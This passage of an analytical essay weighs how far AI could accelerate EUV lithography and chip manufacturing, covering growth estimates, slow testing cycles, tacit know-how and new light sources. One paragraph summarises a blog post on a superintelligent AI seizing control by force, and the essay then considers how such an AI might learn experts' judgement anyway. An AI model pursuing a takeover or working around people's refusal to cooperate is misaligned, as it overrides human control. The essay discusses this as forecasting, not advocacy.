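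But the newcomer would first need a machine worth copying, and by the seventh year it would be running about 140 of them. The estimate of one doubling a year is also based on American manufacturing as a whole and the cost of humanoid robots, neither of which is much evidence about EUV mirrors. Davidson and Hadshar describe their work as rough, and say that one slow-improving kind of equipment could hold back everything else. Lithography machines could plausibly be that equipment.

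Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, which introduces a later podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, goes further. It lists arguments for doubling times of a week and for the view that runaway self-improvement is more likely in physical industry than in software. If the number of machines doubled every week, it would double three times before one 23-day collector test finished, so engineers would be building machines much faster than they could learn how the machines wear.

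### Why learning might be slow

An engineer who develops AI models at a Samsung chip factory argues in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that physical processes limit how much AI could speed up chipmaking. The engineer estimates that artificial general intelligence (AGI) doing all digital office work at ten times human speed, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth of advanced chipmaking capacity only from 14% a year to about 17 or 18% over the next two to three years. A wafer can take months to pass through a fab, some faults in new equipment appear only after it has run for weeks or months, and assembling and installing an EUV machine takes seven to nine months.

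The engineer calls the growth figure a guess. If growth rises in proportion to speed, Amdahl's formula implies that office work takes up only about 19 to 26% of the time. That might be right for a fab with a settled process, but a toolmaker in the middle of a redesign probably spends more time deciding what to do. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML make more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years, about three times its current output.

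The best reply is that a long wait need not limit growth, though this holds better for output than for learning. When a reader of the industrial-explosion essay objected that new mines take years to build, one of its authors answered that people could start more of them at once. If mines take three years and the economy doubles every year, people have to start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the last. Zeiss could likewise start more mirrors, given enough equipment and staff. By starting a hundred mirrors today, it could learn which of a hundred methods works best, but the next improvement would still have to wait until somebody had measured them.

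Unrecorded skills cause another delay. One reader of the essay gave the example of a machine with a loose screw that staff know to tighten before using it. No manual mentions the screw, so an AI system would have to learn about it on the job. An insider system has a good chance of learning it, because someone can correct the system when it fails, as people did in the mirror study. Mistakes on an EUV machine in production would cost much more, so ASML might let its AI make them on a practice module first. An outsider can learn the quirks of its own prototype in the same way, but not those that appear only in customers' fabs.

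Gilli and colleagues emphasise that the know-how is scattered among thousands of suppliers. In the model, each supplier has its own trials and waiting times. If a change to the light source takes ten weeks to test and the matching change to a mirror takes 40, the combined design takes at least 40. AI systems at both companies could agree on specifications in minutes instead of waiting for the next meeting, which would help with the kind of conflict that ASML and its suppliers now resolve over several rounds, but the companies would still have to wait for the slowest test. A newcomer has a bigger problem than agreeing on specifications, because it first has to find or create the suppliers.

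People may also refuse to share what they know. *Silicon leash*, a post on a personal blog, argues that a superintelligent AI that seized control by force would still depend on human cooperation for at least a decade. It says that even total surveillance would not reveal why an expert feels that something is wrong with a production run. As evidence that such knowledge is hard to obtain, the post says that Samsung has failed to match TSMC's yields since 2018 or 2019 despite having the same equipment and a similar research budget.

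This probably overstates how much the AI would need from the expert. If it could see the same sensor readings and find out later whether she was right, it might learn to predict her judgement without knowing her reasons. It could also learn from its own trials. Samsung's difficulties show that having the machines is not enough, but not how long an AI system with them would need.

Engineers and chipmakers can also refuse for more ordinary reasons. An engineer who expects an AI system to replace her has little incentive to explain her tricks to it, and a chipmaker has little incentive to give a toolmaker its recipes. Toolmakers can try to pay for both, with bonuses for engineers and cheaper service for chipmakers. A newcomer can pay too, as the recruits in Shenzhen show, but it can't buy the records of machines it never installed.

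### Tools that need less of the old know-how

Both cases so far assume that AI has to acquire the existing know-how, but it might instead help engineers design a tool that doesn't need it. One reader of the industrial-explosion essay proposed building an automated supply chain from scratch in a special zone, run by AI, because adapting old factories means dealing with their unwritten rules.

Penkov and colleagues cite an automated evaporation system that deposits a sacrificial calibration layer on every sample and uses it to decide how to proceed, so nobody has to remember the deposition rate or notice that the notebook is out of date. Penkov's agent went wrong at this point and made two bad mirrors, which a tool with a built-in measurement could have prevented. But people designed the evaporation system, and it still needs someone to write the procedure in advance.

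There is a little evidence that AI can help with the design itself. Penkov and colleagues also cite a project in which frontier AI models designed the control system for a scanning helium microscope. The researchers compared it only qualitatively with manual control. A control system is also easier to revise than a mirror or vacuum chamber, because engineers can change its software without making new parts.

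For lithography, the best-known alternatives are new light sources. Gilli and colleagues mention sources based on particle accelerators, including steady-state microbunching, which packs electrons so tightly in a ring that they emit light in step. Researchers at Tsinghua University are moving from a laboratory demonstration of microbunching towards a dedicated facility. Such a source would need no tin droplets, so much of what ASML and Cymer learned about them would become irrelevant. Gilli and colleagues say China's "most rational bet" is to skip to a technology without an established leader, but that none of these sources is close to replacing ASML's. They don't suggest that AI designed any of them.

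An accelerator also wouldn't solve the Shenzhen team's trouble with the optics, and the team can already make EUV light. It would still need mirrors, stages and a clean machine, and would have to learn how to keep an accelerator running in a fab. Neither its AI system nor ASML's would start with fault records for the new source. That is the attraction for a newcomer, but ASML would still have records from 300 machines for everything else.
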